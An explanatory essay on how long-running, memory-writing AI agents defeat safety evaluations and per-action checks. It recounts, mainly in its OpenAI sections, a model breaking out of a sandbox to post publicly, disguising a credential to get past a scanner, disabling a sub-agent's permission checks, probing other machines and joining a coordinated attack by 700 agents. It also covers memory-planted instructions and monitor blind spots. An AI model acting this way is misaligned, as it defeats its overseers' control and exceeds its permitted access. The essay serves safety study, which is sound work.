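Clymer and colleagues propose lengthening runs gradually to deal with drift. A developer might allow runs of one day at first, then several days, then a week, and watch whether violations become more frequent. This should work for failures that occur independently and do limited damage. It offers less protection against a model that waits for a good opportunity, or against many copies that fail together, because the first failure could be catastrophic.

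Testing at full length avoids any assumption about k. By the 3/n rule, three hundred clean three-week runs would put an upper bound of 1% on the chance of failure per run. They would take about 150,000 hours, the same total needed with one-hour tests if the failure rate is constant. The runs could be done in parallel, but someone would still have to check more than seventeen years of agent activity. A significant change to the model or its harness could mean starting again.

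Testers can use fewer resources by starting tests in the middle of recorded runs. *AURA-Eval* (2026) finds the point where something risky enters a run, such as a malicious instruction in a web page, and the agent's first decisive action afterwards. It then gives the model under test the record up to just before the reasoning that leads to that action. This lets testers repeat the critical decision many times without rerunning the earlier steps.

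In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took the beginnings of real conversations with an earlier model and had an unreleased model write the next response. They used these responses to predict rates of misbehaviour, then compared the predictions with the actual rates after release. In a study of GPT-5.4, when the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

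That is good evidence that realistic starting points help predict a model's next response. Agents are harder to test this way because a realistic restart needs the same files, accounts and websites as the original run. The recorded history also comes from another model. Menon and colleagues' results suggest that a new model could look worse than it is after a weak predecessor's mistakes. It might look better than it is after a careful predecessor's work.

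Developers could avoid this last problem by recording long runs of the new model itself. Twenty three-week runs would provide 10,080 hourly starting points. Continuing from each for one hour would bring the total to about 20,000 hours, far less than 150,000. But the tests would still come from only twenty histories. If one history in fifty led the agent into a situation where it was likely to misbehave, all twenty would miss it with a probability of

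0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%.

For an agent with months of saved notes, each history would also take months to record. An hour's continuation could miss a failure that takes several days to develop. For example, the agent might copy a customer table into a folder and leak it only when it publishes that folder the following week. Testers could run longer continuations, but running three days from each of the 10,080 starting points would take about 726,000 hours.

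## Behaviour as a function of the prompt when the agent writes its own memory

Testers can restart an agent from a recorded history because language models have so far had a convenient property. While the weights stay fixed, a model's output depends only on its prompt and on chance. The model draws its output y from the distribution

P( y | x; θ ),

where x is the prompt and θ stands for the weights. The model that developers audit before release is therefore the model that people use.

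The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* says that a government institute testing a model for dangerous capabilities is testing the same fixed object the developer intends to ship, so its findings stay valid until the next update. Chan says in a conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, that many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single static model. Wilf-Townsend (2025) asks in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* whether regulation, which has struggled even with static models, could keep up with models that learn.

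An audit's results apply only as long as the tested prompts resemble the ones in real use. An agent with a memory file writes part of its own prompt, so the resemblance also depends on what the agent writes to that file after the audit.

### A new input or a new function

An agent that saves text draws its output from P( y | x, m_t; θ ), where m_t is the memory it reads in session t. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, describe how the memory changes with an equation that simplifies to

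m_{t+1} = U( m_t, h_t ).

Here h_t is the record of the session, and U is the procedure that writes the memory. The weights θ are the same in every session. An auditor with a copy of m_t could therefore reproduce the agent's behaviour, apart from random variation, but the usual audit starts with an empty memory.

Behaviour can change a great deal without any change to the function. Suppose an agent with an empty memory skips a required approval in 1% of sessions. The first time it does so, it records the shortcut as normal procedure, and with that note in its prompt it skips the approval in 60% of sessions. After a hundred sessions, the chance that the note exists is

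1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The average rate in the next session is then 0.63 × 60% + 0.37 × 1%, or about 38%. These numbers are invented, but they show how an accurate audit can go out of date. Its figure of 1% still holds for an agent with an empty memory.

If the agent's experience also adjusts its weights, the function itself changes, and the same prompt with the same memory can produce different behaviour a month later. To bring back the old behaviour, the developer would have to restore the old weights as well as the old memory file. The developer also couldn't read through the weights, which are billions of numbers, to find out what the agent had learned.

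Written memory and weight changes are both forms of *continual learning*, meaning lasting change in an agent after deployment. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi et al., 2026) reports that memory features are already in wide use, while weight changes after deployment are still a research topic. It can be hard to tell from outside which one a system uses. When OpenAI improved ChatGPT's memory in 2025, some users wondered whether it was adjusting the weights for each person. Commenters decided that ChatGPT was more likely looking up old sessions and reading a written summary of the user, because it either knew something from another session or didn't, and they would have expected vaguer recall from changed weights.

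### Old values and new beliefs

In his 2025 post *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Seth Herd argues that memory can change how an agent applies its values even if the values stay the same, because an agent pursues its goals according to its beliefs about the world. An agent that has learned to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people will apply those values very differently if it concludes that some animals or AIs are people too and stores that conclusion. Herd compares this to a child who becomes vegetarian after learning where meat comes from.

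Herd expects developers to add memory anyway because agents without it make poor employees. He compares them to people with a rare form of amnesia who can't learn anything new. They could follow written instructions for simple office work but would never learn from experience which mistakes to watch for. Memory also saves money because developers don't have to pay a model to work out the same solution repeatedly.

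Ideally, developers would let an agent learn useful things but stop it from learning anything that changes its alignment. Herd doubts that they can separate the two neatly. It is easy to tell a harmless note about which folder to use for reports from a note that AI agents are a type of person. But an agent stores a conclusion because it expects the conclusion to affect what it does later, so developers can't use usefulness alone to decide which notes to block. For example, the note "customers rarely read the second page" could help an agent write clearer letters or hide a fee.

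The argument strongly supports the claim that such changes are possible, but gives little indication of how often they happen. Herd's evidence consisted of anecdotes, such as chatbots that claimed to be self-aware and groups of models whose long conversations turned radical. He said he had neither studied these closely nor reproduced them. He knew of no agent at the time that directed its own learning in the way he had in mind. He suggested giving simple agents a memory in a text-based virtual world and watching how their beliefs developed.

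### When safety training is no longer the last change

Herd also co-wrote the 2026 series of posts *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* with Subramani, Arike and four others, so the series isn't independent support for his argument. It asks how learning after deployment would affect existing safety methods. The third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, says that these methods have so far had a "last-mover advantage", because a developer trains, tests and releases the model, and nothing afterwards changes what the safety training did. With continual learning, the agent keeps changing as it works, so safety training no longer comes last.

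As a result, developers lose control over how the agent generalises, or extends what it has learned to new situations. Before release, they can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour and mix in examples of good behaviour. After release, nobody selects the agent's jobs this way, and it learns to do well at whatever job it gets. Subramani and colleagues compare this to people becoming less honest about their time when they bill by the hour, or more manipulative when they work in sales. They also cite an experiment that trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI.

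Learning from long jobs could also remove the reward bound, because the result of a three-week job might determine how the weights are updated for the agent's actions on the first day. Subramani and colleagues think jobs lasting weeks might put more pressure on a model to reason about distant consequences. The reward bound still strictly holds for an agent that only writes notes, but a note about which tactics brought good results could affect its behaviour much as a weight update would. For agents whose weights change, the researchers suggest a short round of training each day to reinforce the intended character before the agent goes back to work.

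The agent might also revise its own goals by thinking about them. Richard Ngo describes one version of this, value systematization, in which an agent starts treating its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Some people move from everyday morality to utilitarianism this way. Subramani and colleagues list several things that might prompt an agent to do the same. It may notice that helpfulness and honesty sometimes conflict and decide to rank one above the other, or it may face a situation where nobody has told it what people want. Developers may also encourage such reflection. In its constitution for Claude, for example, Anthropic says it hopes the model will examine its core values and endorse them.

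Other researchers doubt that agents will go this far. An agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching, and good initial values might survive the question anyway. Subramani and colleagues reply that planning already involves questioning smaller goals, so even an agent built purely for competence will have the habit. They admit it is less obvious that the habit would extend to the agent's highest goals. Whichever side is right, memory matters, because without it any conclusion an agent reaches about its goals disappears at the end of the chat. An agent with memory can save the conclusion and act on it for months, as can any copies that share the memory.

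Continual learning also weakens the protection developers get from leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data. An agent could find the missing material after release and retain it. A malicious user could also supply it one piece at a time, which would make it harder for a filter to recognise than if it all arrived at once.

### Why auditors can't easily invent months of memories

Auditors could test the agent with a realistic memory already in place. Automated tools can put today's models through thousands of scenarios, and auditors could add a large file of invented notes to each one. The main objection, which Subramani and colleagues credit to Alex Mallen, is that auditors can make the file long enough but will struggle to reproduce the chains of cause and effect in a real one.

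For example, an agent that manages rented flats might note in March that a plumber overcharged, and stop using him. In April it hires a cheaper plumber and promises a tenant that the repair will last. In June the pipe bursts, and the tenant threatens to sue. The agent now has to decide what to tell the landlord about the promise. Each note depends on what the agent did earlier and how other people responded. To invent the agent's memory file for June, auditors would need three months of matching invoices, emails and bank records, and the agent might realise it was in a test if any of these disagreed.

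The notes should also be ones this agent would have written. Another model could fill the file in minutes, but its notes would reflect its own choices, as the recorded histories did in Menon and colleagues' experiments. Auditors could instead have the agent itself work through the three months with simulated tenants. That would be faster than waiting until June, but the notes would be only as realistic as the tenants, and auditors would need many histories to see how much those months could vary.

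A developer could keep auditing the agent during deployment, which would take considerable resources, or audit it without memories and hope the results still hold once it has them. Subramani and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about the second option when the memory is readable text and can't move the agent too far from its original behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to study how behaviour develops over many sessions, and to train monitors that forecast it from the agent's current state and upcoming inputs. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, the fourth post in the series, explains how they think this could fail. Small differences in early experience might lead to very different behaviour later, or the agent might have several stable patterns of behaviour, only some of which appear in tests. A single long run could reveal either problem but couldn't rule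 either out.

### What agents forget or ignore

Zhu and colleagues used a benchmark called AgingBench to test how well agents remember over many sessions. Their software generated conversations about subjects such as household budgets, software projects and research papers, and inserted facts for the agent to remember. Some facts changed later, and similar facts about other people or projects accumulated. The main experiments ran for 50 sessions and included ten rounds of questions. The researchers compared ten memory systems without changing the model's weights.

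The table shows two kinds of error for four of the systems. "Lost" is the share of facts missing from memory at the end, and "outdated" is the share of changed facts for which the agent gave an old version.

| Memory system | Lost, GPT-4o mini | Lost, GPT-6 Luna | Outdated, GPT-4o mini | Outdated, GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over stored conversations (Naive RAG) | 0% | 0% | 57% | 54% |
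| Notes the model manages itself | 76% | 9% | 50% | 6% |
| Notes the system repeatedly consolidates | 88% | 97% | 19% | 4% |
| MemoryOS | 0% | 0% | 87% | 85% |

A newer model helped greatly when it wrote its own notes, but hardly at all when it only read search results. Consolidated notes kept up with changes but lost most of the facts. Changing the model could also damage an existing memory. With consolidated notes, switching between two versions of Claude Haiku at session 30 raised the share of stored facts lost by 64 percentage points, compared with a run without the switch.

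These errors were often hard to notice. As similar facts accumulated, agents that searched their stored conversations rarely said they didn't know and increasingly gave someone else's value. The instructions asked for only a value, which discouraged agents from saying they didn't know. But when the researchers asked for a piece of work that depended on the same fact, accuracy fell further, and most of the failed replies still looked complete.

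AgingBench measures performance and doesn't test whether an agent behaves safely. Its results do make it more plausible that an agent could lose a rule recorded only in its notes, if it loses most of its stored facts. The benchmark also leaves out the chains of cause and effect that worry Mallen, because software generated the conversations in advance and the agent's answers didn't alter them.

In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) tested whether agents act on what they remember. In one episode, a simulated user tells the agent a fact, such as an agreed refund, and forbids it to act yet. In some series, the fact changes in a later episode. In a further episode, the agent is asked to do a task that depends on the fact, such as paying the refund, without being told the amount again. The researchers checked that the agent could find the answer only in its memory, and counted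 a success only if it completed the task during that episode. The study scored 23,440 episodes and cost about $43 to run.

In the pilot study, agents without memory never succeeded at these tasks. With memory, results on changed facts depended heavily on how the memory worked. Agents that used search succeeded between 30% and 95% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of work, while agents with a regularly rewritten summary succeeded at least 80% of the time. The pilot's search results included the correct, latest value in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them.

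This study also measures performance, but it matters for predicting an agent's behaviour from its memory, because a line in the memory file may have no effect. That would be worrying if the line were a safety rule, though welcome if it were a bad habit.

One result does concern safety. In an extra test on changed refunds, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded only 75% of the time even with the full history in its prompt, while the three models in the main study had always succeeded with the full history. In some transcripts, it quoted the remembered amount but asked for a supervisor's approval instead of paying, because the only evidence for the amount was its own earlier messages repeating the user's claim. Mishra and Mishra call this arguably correct behaviour. They tested it in only one kind of work, and Claude Sonnet 5 didn't behave this way.

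### Rules and habits that outlast a session

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an agent saves an instruction from someone who had no authority to give it. In the first session, the agent came across such an instruction during ordinary work, and the researchers checked whether it had entered the agent's memory. They then removed the source of the instruction and gave the agent a legitimate task in a new session. The main study ran each of 288 cases three times on two agent products, OpenClaw and Claude Code, with both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, for a total of 3,456 episodes.

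When the agent had retained an instruction from outside content, it followed that instruction in the later session 59% to 76% of the time, depending on the product and model. On average, in 56% of these cases the agent followed the instruction, completed the user's task and did nothing that the judge, another AI model, considered abnormal. Separability across sessions fails here because a monitor reviewing only the later session would have seen an apparently normal run with no malicious text in the new material.

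The instructions also persisted through unrelated work. A follow-up with Claude Code tested agents that had initially retained a rule. With GPT-5, they followed it 70% of the time when tested immediately afterwards and 60% of the time after four other sessions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate fell from 62.5% to 50%.

These percentages don't measure how often ordinary users would suffer such an attack. The main ones leave out cases where the agent never saved the rule, and the first task asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention, which probably made it more likely to save a rule. Wang and colleagues warn that other stored material may have carried over in the main study, so they don't attribute its results to memory alone. A smaller experiment with Claude Haiku 5.5 gives better evidence of memory's effect because only the agent's own memory carried over. Agents made the attacker's choice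 in about 40% of all cases after exposure to the instruction, compared with 2.5% without it.

Agents can also become less safe through their own experience, without anyone planting an instruction. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B before and after it accumulated memories. Its refusal rate for harmful instructions fell by 45%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In a separate test, models with a memory of past successes and failures sometimes behaved unsafely, although none had done so without it. The researchers found that specific incidents in an agent's experience could trigger such changes, so the decline needn't be gradual.

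This is the most direct evidence that an audit with an empty memory can give the wrong answer about safety. It comes from a few set-ups and doesn't show how large the effect is in newer agents or common products. But text memory alone produced the effect, which is some reason to doubt that results from an audit without memories will carry over to agents with memories.

### Reading, filtering and erasing memories

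Stored text can help the people supervising an agent as well as harm them. Subramani and colleagues point out that a monitor could read the agent's notes along with its reasoning and actions to get an overview of what the agent knows. Developers could filter what the agent kept, instead of guessing which parts of its input it would learn from. An honest agent that remembered its past work could explain its decisions better. One commenter suggests that what an agent chooses to remember may reveal its values more reliably than its answers do.

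If an agent misunderstands a rule in an unfamiliar situation, developers might also be able to correct it the same day instead of waiting for the next model. Subramani and colleagues think such a correction might last longer than the usual remedy of adding an instruction to the prompt. They aren't sure that methods for teaching an agent new skills would work as well for teaching it good behaviour.

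In their fourth post, they recommend agents like Claude Code, which has to take a visible step to write a new memory and keeps its memories in plain-language files that people can edit or revert. They expect that adopting text memory early would make it harder to abandon later, because developers would build other software around it and use the files to find faults. A disadvantage of text is that anyone who copies the files also copies what the agent has learned.

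Erasing the whole memory file is the surest way to return the agent to the condition in which auditors tested it, provided that its weights haven't changed and it left nothing relevant in other files. But in Mishra and Mishra's pilot, agents without memory failed every task that depended on an earlier fact, so an operator who cleared the file after three weeks of work would lose much of what made the agent useful. Most operators would probably prefer to delete only the harmful notes.

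Inspecting an agent's memory can miss what is influencing its behaviour. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with Claude Haiku 5.5, agents made the attacker's choice in six cases per type of attack even though the check had found no complete rule in memory. A note can also look innocent on its own, like a reminder to keep an old export script.

Deleting a false note may leave its effects behind. Suppose the agent managing flats wrongly records that tenants have agreed to late-night repairs, then uses the note to write a summary for the landlord, a booking script and an email template. Deleting the note leaves all three in place, and the agent might learn the same false fact again from its own summary. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 683 papers in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* and found little evidence on correcting such later products of a bad memory, or on whether a correction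 lasts once the agent resumes learning. They point out that an attack needs only one route to succeed, while a recovery has to cover every place from which the bad information could return.

Text may also be too limited for some work. Subramani and colleagues quote Steven Byrnes, who argues that an AI couldn't invent new fields of knowledge, each building on the last, using only notes and a context window. If he is right, developers working on the hardest research problems will want agents whose weights change. Subramani and colleagues think companies might keep such agents mostly for internal use and sell frozen snapshots, auditing each one before release. Customers would once again be using the model that auditors had tested, at least until they gave it a memory. But the company's own staff would be using an agent that had changed since its last audit.

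## Action-by-action checks and OpenAI's long-running model

A developer who can't audit an agent for every situation in advance can still check its actions as it works. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), many safety controls for AI assistants apply to individual actions. They block forbidden actions and ask the user to approve sensitive ones. MONA uses a similar judgement to train an agent, whereas these checks don't change the agent's weights and only limit what it may do next.

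The safety argument for action-by-action checks is that a run is acceptable if every action in it is acceptable. This applies the separability premise within a run.

### From acceptable actions to an acceptable run

Let A be the set of actions that the check allows, and let G be the set of runs that the developer would accept. For a run of n actions, a₁ to a_n, the argument needs the following to be true:

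if every a_i is in A, then (a₁, …, a_n) is in G.

Action-by-action checks are enough only if every unacceptable run contains at least one action that the check would stop. Some harms meet this condition. If the only worry is that an agent will delete a customer database with a single command, a rule against that command works equally well however long the agent has been running.

Other harms depend on how the actions combine. Suppose an office lets an agent buy supplies, with a limit of $100 per purchase and a monthly budget of $1,000. If x_i is the price of purchase i, the check requires

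x_i ≤ 100 for every i,

while the office wants

x₁ + x₂ + … + x_n ≤ 1,000.

The first condition guarantees the second for up to ten purchases. An agent that makes thirty purchases at $90 each passes every check and spends $2,700. The limit fails here only because the agent makes more purchases. Lowering it to $33 would protect the budget over thirty purchases, but would also forbid a single $90 chair that the office could easily afford. If the number of purchases is unlimited, no per-purchase limit above zero protects the budget.

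The order of actions can matter too. An agent that backs up a folder and then deletes it keeps a copy of the files, but an agent that deletes the folder first loses them. Both runs consist of the same two commands, so checking each command separately gives the same result for both.

A property of a run is *step-level* if someone can establish it by examining the actions one at a time, and *trajectory-level* if it depends on how the actions combine. A check that runs before each step can still protect a trajectory-level property if it takes the earlier steps into account. For example, the office could keep a running total and refuse any purchase that would take the total above $1,000.

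The running total works because the office knew which quantity to add up and could see every purchase. Nobody has a similar running total for whether an agent is gradually getting around a restriction. Agents can also adapt to a check. If the software refuses a $400 desk, the agent might order the top, legs and drawers separately, and each order would pass. A per-purchase limit gives an agent that wants the desk a reason to place a series of orders that the limit can't detect.

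### The model that kept trying

OpenAI's post, dated 20 July 2026, is about a general-purpose model it had built to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI then gave some of its staff access to the model and monitored its behavior. The model behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations hadn't revealed, and OpenAI paused access.

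In one incident, during an internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better way to reduce the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit results publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It was running in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to block outside access, but after an hour it found a weakness and made the submission. Earlier models hadn't found a weakness and gave up on that part of the task.

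OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The result was harmless, and arguably good for the contest, but OpenAI couldn't take the submission back, and a confidential document would have been just as hard to retract.

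Posting on GitHub broke the instructions in a single step, so this incident isn't a case of acceptable steps adding up to an unacceptable run. The sandbox was meant to block the post, but it failed because the model kept testing it for longer than earlier models had. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of finding a way out in each minute of trying. An agent that gives up after five minutes gets out about 5% of the time, and one that tries for an hour gets out about 45% of the time. A good record with the first agent would partly reflect its lack of persistence, and would be much weaker evidence of how secure the sandbox was.

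The other main incident is more relevant to the office's work. The model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved, and it noticed that their solutions were private. It tried to get them from the system that ran the evaluation, but a scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login credential. The model then disguised the credential so that the scanner no longer recognised it. OpenAI concludes that each step in a run can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the outcome, and that a model working over long periods can learn what an approval system fails to detect.

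An unusual way of handling a piece of text may be harmless in an ordinary program, but it looks more suspicious just after a scanner has blocked that text. A check with no record of that first refusal can't use it as evidence.

However, the model stated in its comments to the user and in its written reasoning that it was trying to get round the scanner, so a monitor could have caught it by reading a single message. The incident is therefore good evidence against a scanner that looks only for certain patterns in the model's actions, but weaker evidence that reviewing a whole run would catch a model that did not state its reasons.

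### Reviewing the run as it grows

OpenAI attributes the problem to several features of long runs. A persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and evaluations designed for models that work for shorter periods may miss these actions. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Controls that checked actions one at a time couldn't detect where a run was heading. The company now wants its safeguards to address the question "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

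OpenAI turned the incidents into new evaluations, reasoning that tests should resemble real use in content and length. Models that did better on these evaluations also behaved more safely when staff used them. OpenAI gives no figures for this, but it is encouraging because a model could have learned to pass the new tests without behaving differently elsewhere.

OpenAI also trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, and reports that it stayed aligned for longer as a result. This should help when an agent forgets a rule from the first day. It doesn't address the credential incident, where the model knew about the restriction and described how it was avoiding it. Cases like that call for training against the unwanted actions themselves, which OpenAI says it also did.

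The biggest change to the checks was a monitor that follows the run as it develops and looks for signs that the model is getting around a safety boundary or a restriction set by the user. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can inspect what happened and let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made it easier for users to see the model's actions and the monitor's interventions.

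This monitor is more like the office's running total than its price limit, but it has to judge the purpose of the agent's actions instead of adding prices. It also needs the instructions from the start of the run, since it can't recognise violations of rules it no longer has. OpenAI doesn't explain how the monitor handles a run too long to read at once. If it works from summaries, it could miss the same details that agents lose when their harness condenses earlier work.

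Frequent review also creates false alarms. Suppose the monitor reviews a harmless run 500 times and has a 0.5% chance of raising a false alarm each time. If the reviews were independent, it would interrupt the run at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92%.

Real reviews of the same run overlap, so the true figure would probably be lower. But a user who wants the job finished and has already dismissed several false alarms may dismiss a real one. OpenAI says its first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions without weakening the safeguards.

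### Replaying the incidents

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning the model in a small set of environments where it had misbehaved during internal use. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access, and had seen no serious circumvention by the time of the post several weeks later.

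OpenAI doesn't publish the number of environments or the share of bad actions that the safeguards caught. If the set had included twenty serious incidents and the monitor had caught all of them, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. OpenAI also knew about these incidents when it built the safeguards, so the test shows much more about how they handle familiar problems than how they would handle new ones. OpenAI notes that the model could also act differently in the replays because of chance and imperfect reconstruction.

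In one of the missed cases that OpenAI describes, the model started a second coding agent with its permission checks turned off, although it could have used the tool it needed without doing so. This may have done no harm at the time, but the miss matters for a system of permissions because that single action removed the checks on whatever the second agent did next. In another case, the model detected that a computing resource had disappeared and began logging in to other machines that its user controlled. It also tried and failed to reach machines belonging to other employees. There was no good reason for any of this.

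In a third case, the model's commands kept hanging, so it tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out before it ran. The incident was minor judged by its damage, but the same decision could have ended other people's work on a machine that responded normally.

These facts come from OpenAI's own account, and no outside group has published a check of the test. OpenAI later made its disclosures more regular. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, sets out how the company tracks, investigates and discloses such behaviour, and came with six reports on incidents from the previous six months. This should make incidents less likely to go unmentioned, though outsiders still depend on what the company chooses to record and publish.

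### Monitoring during training

After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI extended its review of whole runs to training. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* added that the company would keep its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment.

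Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the expanded monitoring. Classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, read the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass worrying cases to automated investigators. The investigators examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for that work.

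The first stage looks at one token at a time, but it is less limited than a check on single actions because the model computes its internal activity from all the text in its context window. The activity at one token can therefore reflect what happened hours earlier, but not anything that has dropped out of the context. An investigator with the complete record could notice that older event, but only if a classifier finds some other reason to call for an investigation.

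OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, and expects staff to pause the work if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take about 360 actions in that hour, and the model also needed an hour to find its way to GitHub. Once someone gives the order to stop, a central control system can halt a model's further output within 35 seconds, or three or four actions at the same pace, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on a later OpenAI post.

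### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says the company can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

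Safety cases usually support a decision to put a system into use, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them that way. Buhl and colleagues had already argued in 2024 that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, and they counted training as development. OpenAI's proposal adds a procedure for deciding whether a particular training run may go ahead.

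卜 describes that procedure in detail in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The documentation covers alignment training, containment and live monitoring. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and estimates the risk separately in a written dissent, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The company must also be ready to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the argument.

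Some of the technical measures would directly help people judge whole runs. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends storing agents' records in a form nobody can alter. An investigator could then reconstruct what happened without relying on an agent's summary. OpenAI also recommends that the software grading a model in training shouldn't have access to its reasoning. Otherwise training might teach the model to write reasoning that looks good, and the monitor would lose the evidence that made the credential incident easy to understand.

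The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of a model inside or outside the company. OpenAI discovered the long-running model's problems when its staff used it. A safety case for training might have made those problems less likely, but it wouldn't have had to show that the checks on employees' sessions worked.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi calls the proposal a good list of aspirations and thinks carrying it out in full would be a huge improvement. But he doubts it would be a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worries about relying on a list of known risks. He also wants developers to count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model abandons it. Under that rule, the command that timed out in the replay test would rightly count, because it shows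 what the model was willing to do.

OpenAI published the proposal during an eleven-day halt in the training of its most capable models. A model in training had gained limited internet access through a configuration error on 20 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), carrying a Reuters report, dates the restart to 1 October, three days after the proposal. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, so the first runs may have resumed before all of them were in place.

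According to the same report, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several new vulnerabilities. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. A monitor can't judge a whole run if hundreds of steps are missing. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

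By November, OpenAI described safety cases as a process it had introduced. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. The company now also monitors all internal use of models with tools. These measures fill much of the gap that the September guidelines left, although a safety review may require less than a full safety case.

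Outside assessors are also starting to examine the evidence. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will assess whether models have tried to undermine safeguards during internal use, and whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. The credential incident left the second question open. Apollo plans to publish its conclusions, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

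Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed common standards under which companies would have to show adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the requirements for passing the first level would focus on how well people can monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve. The levels would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. It could also miss persistence, because a model might learn to spend an hour looking for a way past a block without getting better at predicting text. One of the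 other evaluations would therefore have to measure how long a model keeps trying.

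## Runs assumed to be isolated and the Hugging Face incident

A monitor that follows a whole run still covers only that run. Many risk estimates treat this as enough because they assume that parallel or successive runs don't affect one another. Under that assumption, an evaluator can measure how often a single run goes wrong and multiply by the number of runs. The assumption relies on two of the premises, no carried state and separability, and extends them to agents that work side by side. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on another company.

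### The same average with a different risk

Suppose 1,200 agents work in parallel, and each has a 0.1% chance of joining an attack. On average, 1.2 agents join. If they act independently, the chance that none joins is

0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 30%,

and the chance that five or more join is below 1%.

Now suppose the agents can read one another's messages. In 599 batches out of 600, nobody proposes an attack. In the remaining batch, one agent does, and a total of 720 agents take part. The average is still 720/600 = 1.2 agents per batch, or 0.1% per agent, so an evaluator who recorded only that rate over many batches couldn't tell the two cases apart. Adding up the risks of single runs gives the right expected number of attackers in both cases, but not the chance that hundreds attack together, which matters if together they can do harm that no single agent could.

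Correlation also makes a clean record less informative. In the second case, a hundred batches would all be clean with a probability of

(599/600)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 85%.

An evaluator who treated them as 120,000 independent clean runs would apply the 3/n rule and put the failure rate below 0.0025% per run, a fortieth of the true rate. The evaluator has really seen only a hundred independent batches, which allow a 3% chance of an attack per batch. More generally, if ρ is the correlation between any two agents' outcomes, n agents tell us about as much about the average rate as

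n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.01, a batch of 1,200 is worth about 92 independent runs. In the example, ρ is about 0.6, and the batch is worth fewer than two.

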